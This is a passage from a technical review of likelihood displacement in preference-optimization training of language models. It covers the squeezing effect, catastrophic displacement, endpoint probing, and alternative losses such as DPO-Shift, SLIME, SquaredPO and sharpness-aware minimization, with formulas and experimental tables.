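The source of the training pairs therefore matters. Training against a dispreferred response that the model wrote itself resembles the push against A, because the response consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigned high probability. A dispreferred response from an outside dataset is more likely to contain tokens like D.

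### When the preferred half cancels the effect

The calculation so far covers only the half of the DPO loss that penalizes the dispreferred response. If the preferred and dispreferred tokens follow exactly the same text, the other half removes the squeezing effect. The two prediction errors are $e^+ - p$ and $e^- - p$, so subtracting one from the other eliminates $p$. In a model with free scores, the step then raises the preferred token's score, lowers the dispreferred token's score by the same amount, and leaves every other score unchanged.

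Suppose raters prefer C to D in the four-token example. A DPO step of size 1 changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.875, 0.068, 0.053 and 0.004. C's probability more than doubles, and the probability of A, the most likely token, falls.

The squeezing effect therefore occurs only after the two responses have diverged. From then on, the two halves of the loss act on different preceding texts, and they cancel only to the extent that the model represents those texts similarly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and expect squeezing to dominate where the texts are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction between the two halves to later work. The strength of the effect in real responses cannot be determined from the softmax calculation alone.

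### Following many responses through a DPO run

For their language-model experiments, Ren and Sutherland used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they repeatedly measured the log-likelihoods of the two responses in the pair, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, preferred responses to other prompts, and random strings of words.

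During SFT on the preferred responses, the dispreferred responses first became slightly more likely and then less likely, although SFT never trained on them. The researchers attribute the rise to their similarity to the preferred responses, and the later fall to the preferred responses growing more likely, which left less probability for all other responses.

DPO made nearly all the tracked responses less likely, and much faster than SFT did at a similar learning rate. The order in which they fell was informative:

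- the preferred responses fell more slowly than their rephrasings;
- the dispreferred responses fell faster than their rephrasings;
- rephrasings of preferred responses fell more slowly than rephrasings of dispreferred ones.

Overlapping gradients can explain this order, because an update that changes a response's probability also moves the probability of its rephrasings somewhat in the same direction. They do not readily explain why so many responses became less likely at once, or which outputs became more likely instead.

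To find where the removed probability went, the researchers took each position in each preferred response, gave the model the prompt and the response's earlier tokens, and recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model now ranked first. The sum over all positions rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight epochs of DPO. The log-probability of the preferred responses had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90 nats.

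A rise of 50 nats means that the model became far more certain of its first choice, not that any one answer became $e^{50}$ times as likely. The first choice can change between measurements, and the chosen tokens need not form a sentence, because each follows the preferred response's earlier words rather than the tokens chosen before it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing certainty encourages the repeated phrases that models sometimes produce after long DPO training.

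The researchers also compared models with zero, one and ten epochs of SFT before DPO, and found that the tracked responses lost probability faster during DPO after more SFT. The researchers attribute this to stronger squeezing, because longer SFT concentrates the model's predictions and leaves the dispreferred responses less likely when DPO begins. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) later described squeezing as the result of "improperly applied gradient ascent" and extended the analysis to GRPO.

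### Making the dispreferred response likelier first

If squeezing comes from lowering the probability of already unlikely responses, making those responses more likely before DPO should weaken the effect. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B by including both the preferred and the dispreferred responses in SFT, then running DPO as usual.

The sum of first-choice log-probabilities dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower than in the ordinary run. The log-probabilities of the other tracked responses fell more slowly. The researchers then generated answers to 1,000 test questions and had two language models compare them with the ordinary run's answers after the same number of DPO epochs.

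| DPO epochs | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, so the extra SFT helped by changing what DPO did. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. The comparison left out answers that had degenerated into repetition. Both models produced such answers, but the modified one did so less often.

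This remedy suits pairs in which both responses are reasonable. It is harder to recommend when the dispreferred responses are instructions for making a weapon, because its first stage teaches the model to produce them.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Squeezing shifts probability to whichever token the model already ranks first, regardless of its meaning, though the meaning matters most to users. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

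Their simplest experiments show both kinds. They used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with, and limited each response to one token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

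| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Preferred token's probability | Notable gains, similar meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no" | Yes, in several forms |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no" | yes, Yeah |
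| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

The model treats each of the "other forms" as a separate token, even though they differ only in capitalization or in a space before the word. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Llama-3-8B's "Yes" had the largest drop in the table, 0.96, but the notable gains went to tokens that a user would read as the same answer. Gemma-2B's "No" lost only 0.21, but some of the gain went to "yes", the opposite answer.

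In all the catastrophic cases, the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar meanings. Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes", even though neither "No" nor "Never" agrees with the statement.

Razin and colleagues got similar results with IPO in place of DPO and with models that had not gone through SFT. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, interference between training examples, or the SFT stage. Most of these are unlikely to be the cause when training uses a single prompt with one-token answers.

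Squeezing does not explain these results either. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so the two halves of the loss cancel as in the four-token example. The preferred token was also usually by far the most likely one, and it lost probability instead of gaining it.

### How unembeddings select the tokens that gain

To raise the score of the preferred token $y^+$ relative to that of the dispreferred token $y^-$, DPO moves the hidden embedding $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, where $W_z$ is the unembedding of token $z$. Each token's score is the inner product of its unembedding and $h$, so this movement changes the score of every token whose unembedding has a component in that direction.

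Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem for very small steps, again treating the hidden embedding as a free parameter. The log-probability of any token $z$ other than the two in the pair changes at the rate

$$w\, W_z \cdot \big(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\big) + c$$

where $w$ is the pair's positive weight and $c$ is the same for every such token. The tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings align best with the difference.

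Directions among unembeddings often correspond to differences in meaning. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, including negation, and subtracting one unembedding from the other removes much of what they share. The difference need not point towards "No". The researchers often found that, in their models, a large part of the difference was perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding.

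An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The unembeddings are (−2, 2) for "No", (−4, 0) for "Never" and (2, 2) for "Yes", and the hidden embedding is (−0.2, 1.5). The scores are 3.4, 0.8 and 2.6. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (2, 2), which is perpendicular to "No" but has an inner product of 8 with "Yes". The table shows one DPO step of size 0.1, first with the hidden embedding frozen and then with it trainable.

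| | No (preferred) | Never (dispreferred) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| After, hidden embedding frozen | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| After, hidden embedding free | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

When the hidden embedding is free to change, the probability of "Yes" rises by 0.14, and most of that comes from the preferred token, "No". This outcome is worse than the one with the embedding frozen, but its loss is lower because the margin between "No" and "Never" grows from 2.6 nats to 3.9, compared with 3.1 when the embedding is frozen.

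Yuan and colleagues proved that single-token pairs behave as intended in the setting shown in the frozen row. They also assumed evenly spread probability, but this only simplifies the formulas. Freezing the embedding protects the preferred token, because then only the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" change, and "Yes" keeps its score.

The GPT-2 result with one-word sentiment labels is also compatible with a free embedding, because the preferred token's probability can rise or fall in that case, depending on the unembeddings.

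Razin and colleagues found it hard to characterize in general which kinds of longer responses gain probability. To study harm in longer text, they turned to refusals, where a judge can easily tell whether the responses that gain probability are acceptable.

### Does one step describe a whole run?

The squeezing calculation describes a single step, but a training run has hundreds or thousands. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (2025, since revised), Wang, Wang and colleagues question whether the effect of one negative step can explain the result of a whole run. If each push against dispreferred responses moves probability towards the same outputs, those pushes should help make the final model's answers more likely throughout training.

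Their test, endpoint probing, works backwards from the finished model. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to the end and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Have the final model answer a set of prompts, always choosing its most likely next token.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient that would make those final answers more likely.
4. Take its inner product with the step that each half of the loss would produce.

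A positive result means that one small step on this half of the loss alone would move the checkpoint towards the final answers, and a negative result means that it would move the checkpoint away from them. The results for the two halves can have opposite signs, and they add up to the result for the whole loss.

DPO's positive half pushes towards preferred responses, and its negative half pushes against dispreferred ones. PPO and GRPO have no fixed pairs. In PPO, the positive half raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected, and the negative half lowers the probability of those that led to less. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, making those that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. NPO, an unlearning loss, keeps only the negative half of DPO.

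| Loss | Models | Positive half | Negative half | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Llama-3.2-3B | – | Towards the final answers, more weakly over time | Same as negative half |
| DPO, new kind of prompt | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B | Towards, later away | Away, later towards | Towards |
| DPO, same kind of prompt as in training | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B | Main push towards | No lasting push towards | Towards |
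| PPO | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B | Towards | Away | Close to zero, slightly away |
| GRPO | Gemma4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-0.6B | Towards | Away | Small, usually fluctuating |

The NPO run is the clearest case of a negative push making the final answers more likely. Wang and colleagues trained the model to forget 200 examples over 70 updates, with no other term in the loss. The push favoured the final answers at every checkpoint they measured, but the cosine between its gradient and the gradient for making those answers more likely shrank towards zero. It is uncertain whether the push would still favour them in a longer run.

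The researchers trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and got different results on held-out UltraFeedback prompts than on HH-RLHF prompts, where the two halves swapped roles. In Qwen3-1.7B, the swap happened between steps 120 and 150. It happened whether the researchers sampled the final answers at random or always took the most likely token.

PPO's gradients were substantial, but their positive and negative halves largely cancelled along the direction of the final answers, which produced the near-zero result. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative halves of PPO and GRPO as keeping the model exploring alternatives. Endpoint probing cannot confirm this, because moving away from the final answers does not necessarily mean finding better ones. In the mathematics run, GRPO's loss as a whole pointed towards the final answers at every checkpoint, although its negative half pointed away from them.

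PPO and GRPO seem to differ from DPO more because of their objectives than because they train on the model's own responses. Two further experiments also trained models on their own responses. In an online version of DPO, Qwen3-1.7B generated new pairs before each update, and the positive and negative halves still swapped roles at around the same steps. In a distillation run, a student model wrote responses and learned from a teacher's probabilities for each token. The negative half supported the final answers throughout that run, while the positive half ended up opposing them.

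### Halves that oppose the final answers can still help

Early in DPO training, the negative half of the loss moves the model away from its final answers, and late in training the positive half does. Wang and colleagues tested whether this opposition is a hindrance or a useful restraint by removing the negative half early and, separately, the positive half late. Both removals lowered the model's win rate, which fits the idea of a restraint.

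They also tried a schedule that gradually moves the weight from the positive half to the negative half. For Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons against the SFT model, while several versions of the schedule won between 83.6% and 87.9%. For Llama3-8B, ordinary DPO won 67.1% and the schedule versions won between 69.5% and 77.5%. These results show that the relative strength of the two halves at each stage affects the quality of the result, but the win rates are not corrected for answer length and do not measure which responses lost probability.

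### What endpoint probing refutes

These results show that negative steps can steer a model away from the answers it eventually gives. This happened during the early part of the run in DPO on new kinds of prompt, and throughout the run in PPO and GRPO. A model's final answers therefore cannot be predicted by repeating the one-step calculation for the negative half alone.

The one-step calculation still holds. Wang and colleagues present their findings as complementing it, since the same redistribution at each step can add up differently under different losses. The measurements also differ, because Ren and Sutherland identified the model's first choice again at each checkpoint and found that the model became more certain of it, while endpoint probing measures support only for the final answers, which it holds fixed. Negative steps could make the model more certain of whichever token currently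 ranks first while positive steps change which token that is, in which case both findings would hold.

The swap in DPO fits one of the squeezing trends. Early in training, the dispreferred responses are still fairly likely and have much in common with any fluent answer, so lowering their probability could also lower that of the final answers. Later, they are much less likely, and squeezing should be stronger. The model's most likely outputs are probably closer to its final answers by then, so concentrating probability on them would help make those answers more likely. But this does not explain why the negative half gave no such lasting support on held-out UltraFeedback prompts.

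Endpoint probing also tests squeezing only indirectly. It measures answers to other prompts, whereas squeezing acts most directly at the positions inside a dispreferred response. And it uses plain gradients, while the DPO and PPO runs used AdamW, which can change a step's direction. A more direct test would apply each half of the loss separately and measure how the first-ranked token changes at those positions over a full training run.

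## Loss functions designed to lower only the dispreferred response

Most losses designed to lower only the dispreferred response's probability change how each training step weights two gradients. Some give more weight to the gradient that raises the preferred response's probability, and others give less weight to the gradient that lowers the dispreferred response's probability.

### The weights in six losses

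Chen, Wu and colleagues derived the two weights for thirteen losses, including the six below. As before, $m$ is the margin, $G$ is the margin gain, and $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the changes in the two log-likelihoods from the reference model. The response lengths are $n^+$ and $n^-$.

| Loss | Weight on preferred gradient | Weight on dispreferred gradient | Ratio at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
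| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta G)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta G)$ | 1 |
| IPO | $2(\tau - G)$ | $2(\tau - G)$ | 1 |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{n^+}\,\sigma(\gamma - \tilde m)$ | $\frac{\beta}{n^-}\,\sigma(\gamma - \tilde m)$ | $n^-/n^+$ |
| CPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \lambda$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | Above 1 |
| KTO | $\lambda^+\sigma'(-\Delta^+)$ | $\lambda^-\sigma'(\Delta^-)$ | $\lambda^+/\lambda^-$ |
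| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-\Delta^+)$ | $\sigma(\Delta^-)$ | 1 |

$\tau$ is IPO's target for the margin gain, $\tilde m$ is β times the margin between per-token log-likelihoods, and $\gamma$ is SimPO's target for $\tilde m$. Each λ is an adjustable constant, and $\sigma'$ is the derivative of $\sigma$. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Its row leaves out a baseline that KTO estimates from mismatched prompts and responses.

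IPO always gives the preferred and dispreferred responses equal weight, as DPO does. So if a DPO step would make both responses in a pair less likely, IPO will also make both less likely at first. Once the margin gain passes its target, IPO's weights turn negative, and the step then narrows the margin again.

DIL-BCE has a separate term for each response, $\log(1+e^{-\Delta^+}) + \log(1+e^{\Delta^-})$. Suppose that in one pair, the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 2 nats and that of the dispreferred response by 4, while in another pair they have risen by 4 and 2 nats respectively. The margin has grown by 2 nats in both pairs, so DPO weights them equally. In the first pair, DIL-BCE gives the preferred response a weight of 0.88 and the dispreferred response 0.018, so the update mostly pushes the preferred response back up. In the second pair the weights are reversed,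 so the update mostly pushes the dispreferred response down. This probably helps to explain why the dispreferred response kept falling and the preferred one stayed steady under DIL-BCE in the runs described earlier.

The push on a dispreferred response also weakens quickly as the response becomes less likely. Its weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.00005 once the response has lost 10 nats, which is only 0.05 nats per token for a 200-token response. KTO's weights shrink whether a response becomes more or less likely, because $\sigma'$ is largest at zero. KTO therefore gives almost no weight to a preferred response that has fallen by 10 nats, while DIL-BCE gives it nearly the maximum.

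SimPO's ratio depends only on the lengths of the two responses. In the pair about a fishtail braid, the preferred response had 268 tokens and the dispreferred one 564, so the ratio is 2.1. The disentanglement band is the range of ratios at which the preferred response does not become less likely and the dispreferred one does not become more likely. The band would be centred on 2.1 if gradient norms grew in proportion to length, but on 1.45 if they grew only with the square root of length. In the second case, at a cosine of 0.8, the band's upper edge would be 1.81. SimPO's ratio would be above that edge, so SimPO would make both responses more likely.

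### Raising the preferred response

The simplest remedy for a falling preferred response is to add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\rm pref} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The new term adds λ to the weight on the preferred gradient and does not change the weight on the dispreferred gradient. CPO combines this term with a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. This loss depends on the margin itself rather than on how much the margin has grown, so pairs can start with different weights. When β is 0.1, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 50 nats starts with a weight of 0.099 from the margin term, about twice that of a tied pair. DPO gives both pairs the same starting weight.

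The added pull toward the preferred response can also keep the dispreferred response from becoming less likely, because a step along the preferred gradient raises the probability of whatever the two responses share. If the two gradients have equal norms and a cosine of 0.8, the dispreferred response becomes more likely once the weight on the preferred gradient exceeds 1.25 times the weight on the dispreferred one.

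With CPO, the ratio of the gradient weight on the preferred response's log-probability to the weight on the dispreferred response's rises during training. If β is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, the ratio is 2 when the margin is zero, 5.2 at 20 nats and 28.8 at 40 nats. Late in training, CPO is therefore close to plain SFT on the preferred responses.

DPO-Positive avoids this by switching its extra pull on only when needed. Pal and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after finding that DPO made preferred responses less likely in pairs with a small edit distance. In the notation used here, Yuan and colleagues give its loss as

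$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta G - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta^+)\big)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. If it becomes less likely than that, the ratio of weights jumps from 1 to $1 + \lambda/\beta$.

Suppose the gradient norms are 1 for the preferred response and 2 for the dispreferred one, the cosine is 0.8 and $\lambda/\beta$ is 4. While the penalty is off, a step changes the preferred response's log-likelihood by −0.6 and the dispreferred response's by −2.4, in units of $\eta w$. While it is on, the changes are +3.4 and +4.0. The preferred response should therefore stay near its starting likelihood, with the penalty on in about 15% of steps. The dispreferred response rises in those steps but still falls by an average of 1.44 per step overall. This calculation assumes small steps and constant gradients.

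Yuan and colleagues compared these losses on the TL;DR summaries with Mistral 7B:

- R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length correction, tended to lower both responses, as DPO did.
- SimPO and IPO lowered the average log-likelihood per token of both.
- CPO, DPO-Positive, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which all add a pull on the preferred response, consistently raised it.
- SPPO, which pulls the two log-likelihoods towards separate targets, raised the preferred response and lowered the dispreferred one.

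SPPO weights the preferred response more heavily than the dispreferred one, so its condition for lowering the dispreferred response's likelihood is stricter than DPO's. That likelihood still fell, which suggests that moderate extra weight on the preferred response can be enough to lower only the dispreferred one. However, the likelihoods of the two responses tended to rise and fall together from step to step under every loss in the comparison.

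### Weakening the push against the dispreferred response

DPO-Shift multiplies the dispreferred half of the DPO loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta^+ - f\beta \Delta^-\big)$$

The ratio of weights becomes $1/f$, so it is 1.05 when $f$ is 0.95 and 2 when $f$ is 0.5. The effect is easiest to see at the start of training, when DPO and DPO-Shift have the same weight $w$. Compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step leaves the preferred log-likelihood higher by

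$$\eta w\,(1-f)\; g^+ \cdot g^-$$

and the dispreferred one higher by $\eta w\,(1-f)\,\|g^-\|^2$. The preferred response therefore benefits whenever the gradients overlap, but the dispreferred response always falls less than it would under DPO, or rises more. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the effect on the margin:

$$\eta w\,(1-f)\left(g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

*DPO-Shift* proves this trade-off for the preferred log-likelihood and a smoothed measure of how many pairs have a positive margin gain. It also reports the signs of the gradient terms in an SFT version of Llama 3-8B on the UltraFeedback test pairs. The inner product was positive in 71.4% of pairs, and the expression in the last bracket was negative in 81.7%.

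The 81.7% figure also applies to DPO, because the same expression determines whether a DPO step makes the dispreferred response less likely. For about four in five of these pairs, a small first DPO step on that pair alone would do so.

In longer runs on Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, a smaller $f$ left both the preferred and dispreferred responses more likely and reduced the share of pairs with a positive margin gain. Lowering $f$ to 0.99 was enough to visibly shift the preferred likelihoods, but it hardly changed that share. Raising $f$ to 1.05 soon made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text.

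Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, go further and add a term that holds the dispreferred response up. SLIME has no reference model and three terms. The first is an SFT term for the preferred response. The second applies to each token $t$ of the dispreferred response:

$$0.1 \times \mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - 1.25\big)^{2.5}$$

Softplus is a smooth version of $\max(0, \cdot)$, so the penalty is small for likely tokens and grows steeply for unlikely ones. Without the factor of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.14 for a token with probability 0.5, 5 for probability 0.05 and 76 for probability 0.001. The third term widens the margin in log-likelihood per token and vanishes when that margin reaches 1.5.

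These settings imply a floor on the probability of dispreferred tokens. When the margin is zero, the second term pushes a token's probability up more strongly than the third pushes it down if that probability is below roughly 0.016. Once the margin reaches 1.5, nothing in the loss pushes the dispreferred response down, and the second term pushes it up. The floor makes sense when dispreferred responses are fluent and partly correct, because it is meant to preserve valid grammar and reasoning. It is poorly suited to instructions for making a weapon, because it would also protect the harmful tokens.

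Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations from 1 to 10, SLIME scored higher than DPO on all three, with 6.15 against 5.15 for Gemma3-4B. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored slightly above DPO on two models and below it on Llama3.2-3B. Removing the floor lowered Gemma3-4B's MT-Bench score to 5.74, but keeping it and raising its exponent from 2.5 to 3 lowered the score to 5.66, so the floor's benefit depends on careful tuning. They do not report how the likelihoods changed.

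### Rebalancing the gradients during training

A fixed weight cannot suit every pair, because gradient norms differ between pairs and change during training. Reward calibration, which Chen, Wu and colleagues developed from the disentanglement band, adjusts the weights of an existing loss as training proceeds. Each update has five steps:

1. Compute the log-likelihoods of the two responses and the weights $d^+$ and $d^-$ that the loss gives them.
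2. Estimate the norms of the two gradients from the output layer, or from the last trainable add-on matrices.
3. Divide the dispreferred norm by the preferred norm to get the target ratio $r^*$, and divide $d^+$ by $d^-$ to get the current ratio $r$.
4. Smooth both ratios with running averages of their logarithms, and limit the correction so that the result stays inside the band.
5. Multiply the preferred gradient by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and the dispreferred gradient by $\sqrt{r/r^*}$, leaving the value of the loss unchanged.

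If the preferred and dispreferred gradients have norms 1 and 2, the target ratio is 2, while DPO's ratio is 1. Calibration then multiplies the preferred gradient by 1.41 and the dispreferred one by 0.71. At a cosine of 0.8, a calibrated step changes the preferred log-likelihood by +0.28 and the dispreferred one by −0.57, compared with −0.6 and −2.4 under DPO. The preferred response now becomes more likely, but the margin grows less than half as fast. At a cosine of 0.95, the changes shrink to +0.07 and −0.14, so training on very similar responses would take much longer to lower the dispreferred one.

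The extra computation lengthened training by about 3% on average for Mistral-7B and 18% for Pythia-410M, where the researchers updated all the weights.

The table gives average benchmark scores without and with calibration. The Pythia averages cover four benchmarks and the other models' averages cover six, so scores are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Loss | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
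| Mistral-7B | DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | +12.18 |
| Mistral-7B | DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | +19.81 |
| Mistral-7B | CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | +0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 | +0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DIL-BCE | 43.72 | 45.05 | +1.33 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 | +1.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 | −1.35 |

The two largest gains almost certainly come from failures in the runs without calibration. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models both scored 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, 29.12 on BBH and 22.70 on ARC. Models trained with different losses would be very unlikely to get the same scores to two decimal places unless both gave the same degenerate answers. The ARC score is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

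Yet the same DPO model scored 37.60 on GSM8K, about as well as the unaffected models. A model that had lost its general abilities could not have done that, so the problem may have been in the evaluation rather than the training. The two-epoch results support this suspicion, since a second epoch would be unlikely to restore a model that the first had ruined. After two epochs, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it, against 36.13 for the baseline.

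When the failed runs are excluded, the effect is small on the larger models. The standard errors for Qwen2.5-7B imply an uncertainty of about 0.85 points in each average, which is larger than DPO's gain of 0.48 points. The gains on Pythia-2.8B are more convincing because calibration raised the average for eight of the nine losses, by 0.25 to 2.30 points.

### Replacing the KL penalty

DPO's derivation starts from an objective that uses the KL divergence to penalize distance from the reference model. Pipano and colleagues replace it with a more general penalty, an f-divergence:

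$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}) = \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $f$ sets the penalty for each ratio between the new and old probabilities, and $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence. The resulting loss has the same form as DPO's, with $f'$ of each ratio in place of its logarithm. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary. For a smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation of this loss works exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

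They also prove that the same loss follows from a weaker objective, which penalizes changes only in responses that appear in the dataset. This objective can favor moving probability to responses outside the dataset. Suppose $f$ has its minimum at a ratio $c$ of at most 1, and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it. Then every solution of the weaker objective gives each response in the dataset at most $c$ times its original probability. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses both fall by at least one nat.

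To avoid this forced loss, $f$ must have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. The condition is necessary, but they do not prove that it is sufficient. Their example of a function that meets it is $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which gives a loss they call SquaredPO:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta^+ e^{-\Delta^+} - \beta \Delta^- e^{-\Delta^-}\right)$$

Because of the exponentials, the loss falls very quickly as the dispreferred response becomes less likely. With β at 0.01 and the preferred response's log-probability unchanged, a 5-nat drop in the dispreferred response's log-probability reduces the loss to about 0.0006. DPO would need the margin between the two responses to grow by 742 nats to reach the same loss. SquaredPO therefore stops lowering the dispreferred response early, before the preferred response has fallen very far with it.

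The formula can also make a dispreferred response more likely, because $\Delta e^{-\Delta}$ peaks at 1 nat and then declines. If training on other pairs has already made a dispreferred response more than 2.7 times as likely as before, its own term in the loss pushes its probability up further. This should be rare when dispreferred responses mostly become less likely, but it is the opposite of what safety training needs.

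Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs. Preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four epochs, the DPO model's summaries won 34.7% of comparisons with the original model's, while the SquaredPO model's won 51.0%. SquaredPO thus prevented the damage from overtraining, but it hardly improved the summaries.

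### Protecting tokens and limiting curvature

All the losses so far, apart from SLIME, treat the dispreferred response as a unit. GAW-PO, the method by Dutulescu and colleagues introduced earlier, weights each of its tokens separately. Besides the inner product with the pair's own preferred gradient, they compute one with the average preferred gradient over the whole dataset. The larger of the two is the score $s_t$ of token $t$, and its weight is

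$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Because the fraction lies between −1 and 1, every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore also weakens the overall push against the dispreferred response, much as DPO-Shift does when $f$ is near one half. But random or uniform weights with the same average performed worse, so part of the benefit comes from choosing the right tokens.

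GAW-PO's clearest advantage over DPO appeared with a very small β, which lets the model move far from the reference. At 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its benchmark performance, while GAW-PO averaged 47.82, up from 41.99 at the usual 0.1. At 0.1, the improvement over DPO was uneven. GAW-PO gained over four points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but on GPQA, a set of science questions, it scored lower than the model did before preference training. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run, although later runs can reuse them.

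*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the optimizer. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) takes a small trial step that increases the loss. It computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and uses that gradient for the actual update.

Their explanation concerns curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the scores change. For two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the curvature is 0.5, and for tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. When training pushes against a token, the prediction error for that token grows, and it grows fastest in directions of high curvature. In a classifier with fixed features, one step multiplies the error in a direction with curvature $k$ by roughly

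$$1 + a\left(k - \rho k^2\right)$$

where $a$ depends on the step size and $\rho$ on the size of SAM's trial step. Without SAM, $\rho$ is zero. If $a$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 1, SAM reduces the growth from 10% to 5% where the curvature is 0.5, and barely changes it where the curvature is 0.02. Luo and colleagues identify this uneven growth as the source of the squeezing effect, in which a push against an unlikely token mainly raises the most likely one.

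In DPO, the trial step raises the loss by making the dispreferred response slightly more likely. This weakens the squeezing effect, which is smaller when the token being pushed down is more likely.

They prove that, for small enough steps with $\rho$ of the right sign, SAM raises the probability of the most likely other token no more than ordinary gradient descent does. Under further conditions, it also lowers the dispreferred token's probability more slowly. Experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B were consistent with these results. Preferred responses became more likely, the model's most likely responses stopped gaining probability, and dispreferred responses lost probability more slowly. A version that applies the trial step only to the output layer adds almost no computing time.

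Researchers have also worked on this problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. ACPO, for example, is a preference loss for these models.

### Likelihood curves and the quality of answers

The best evidence that better likelihood curves improve a model's answers comes from the calibrated Pythia-2.8B models. On AlpacaEval 2, the DPO model with calibration won 70.56% of comparisons with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. The win rate was similar with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. For DIL-BCE, whose curves were already good, the calibrated model won only 51.43%. Chen, Wu and colleagues would expect this pattern if calibration works by correcting the balance of the two gradients.

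But DDRO without calibration had the highest benchmark average for Pythia-2.8B, even though its ratio of weights was visibly outside the band. Calibration lowered that average by 1.35 points. Each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the drop could be noise, but it does not suggest that better-balanced gradients make a more capable model.

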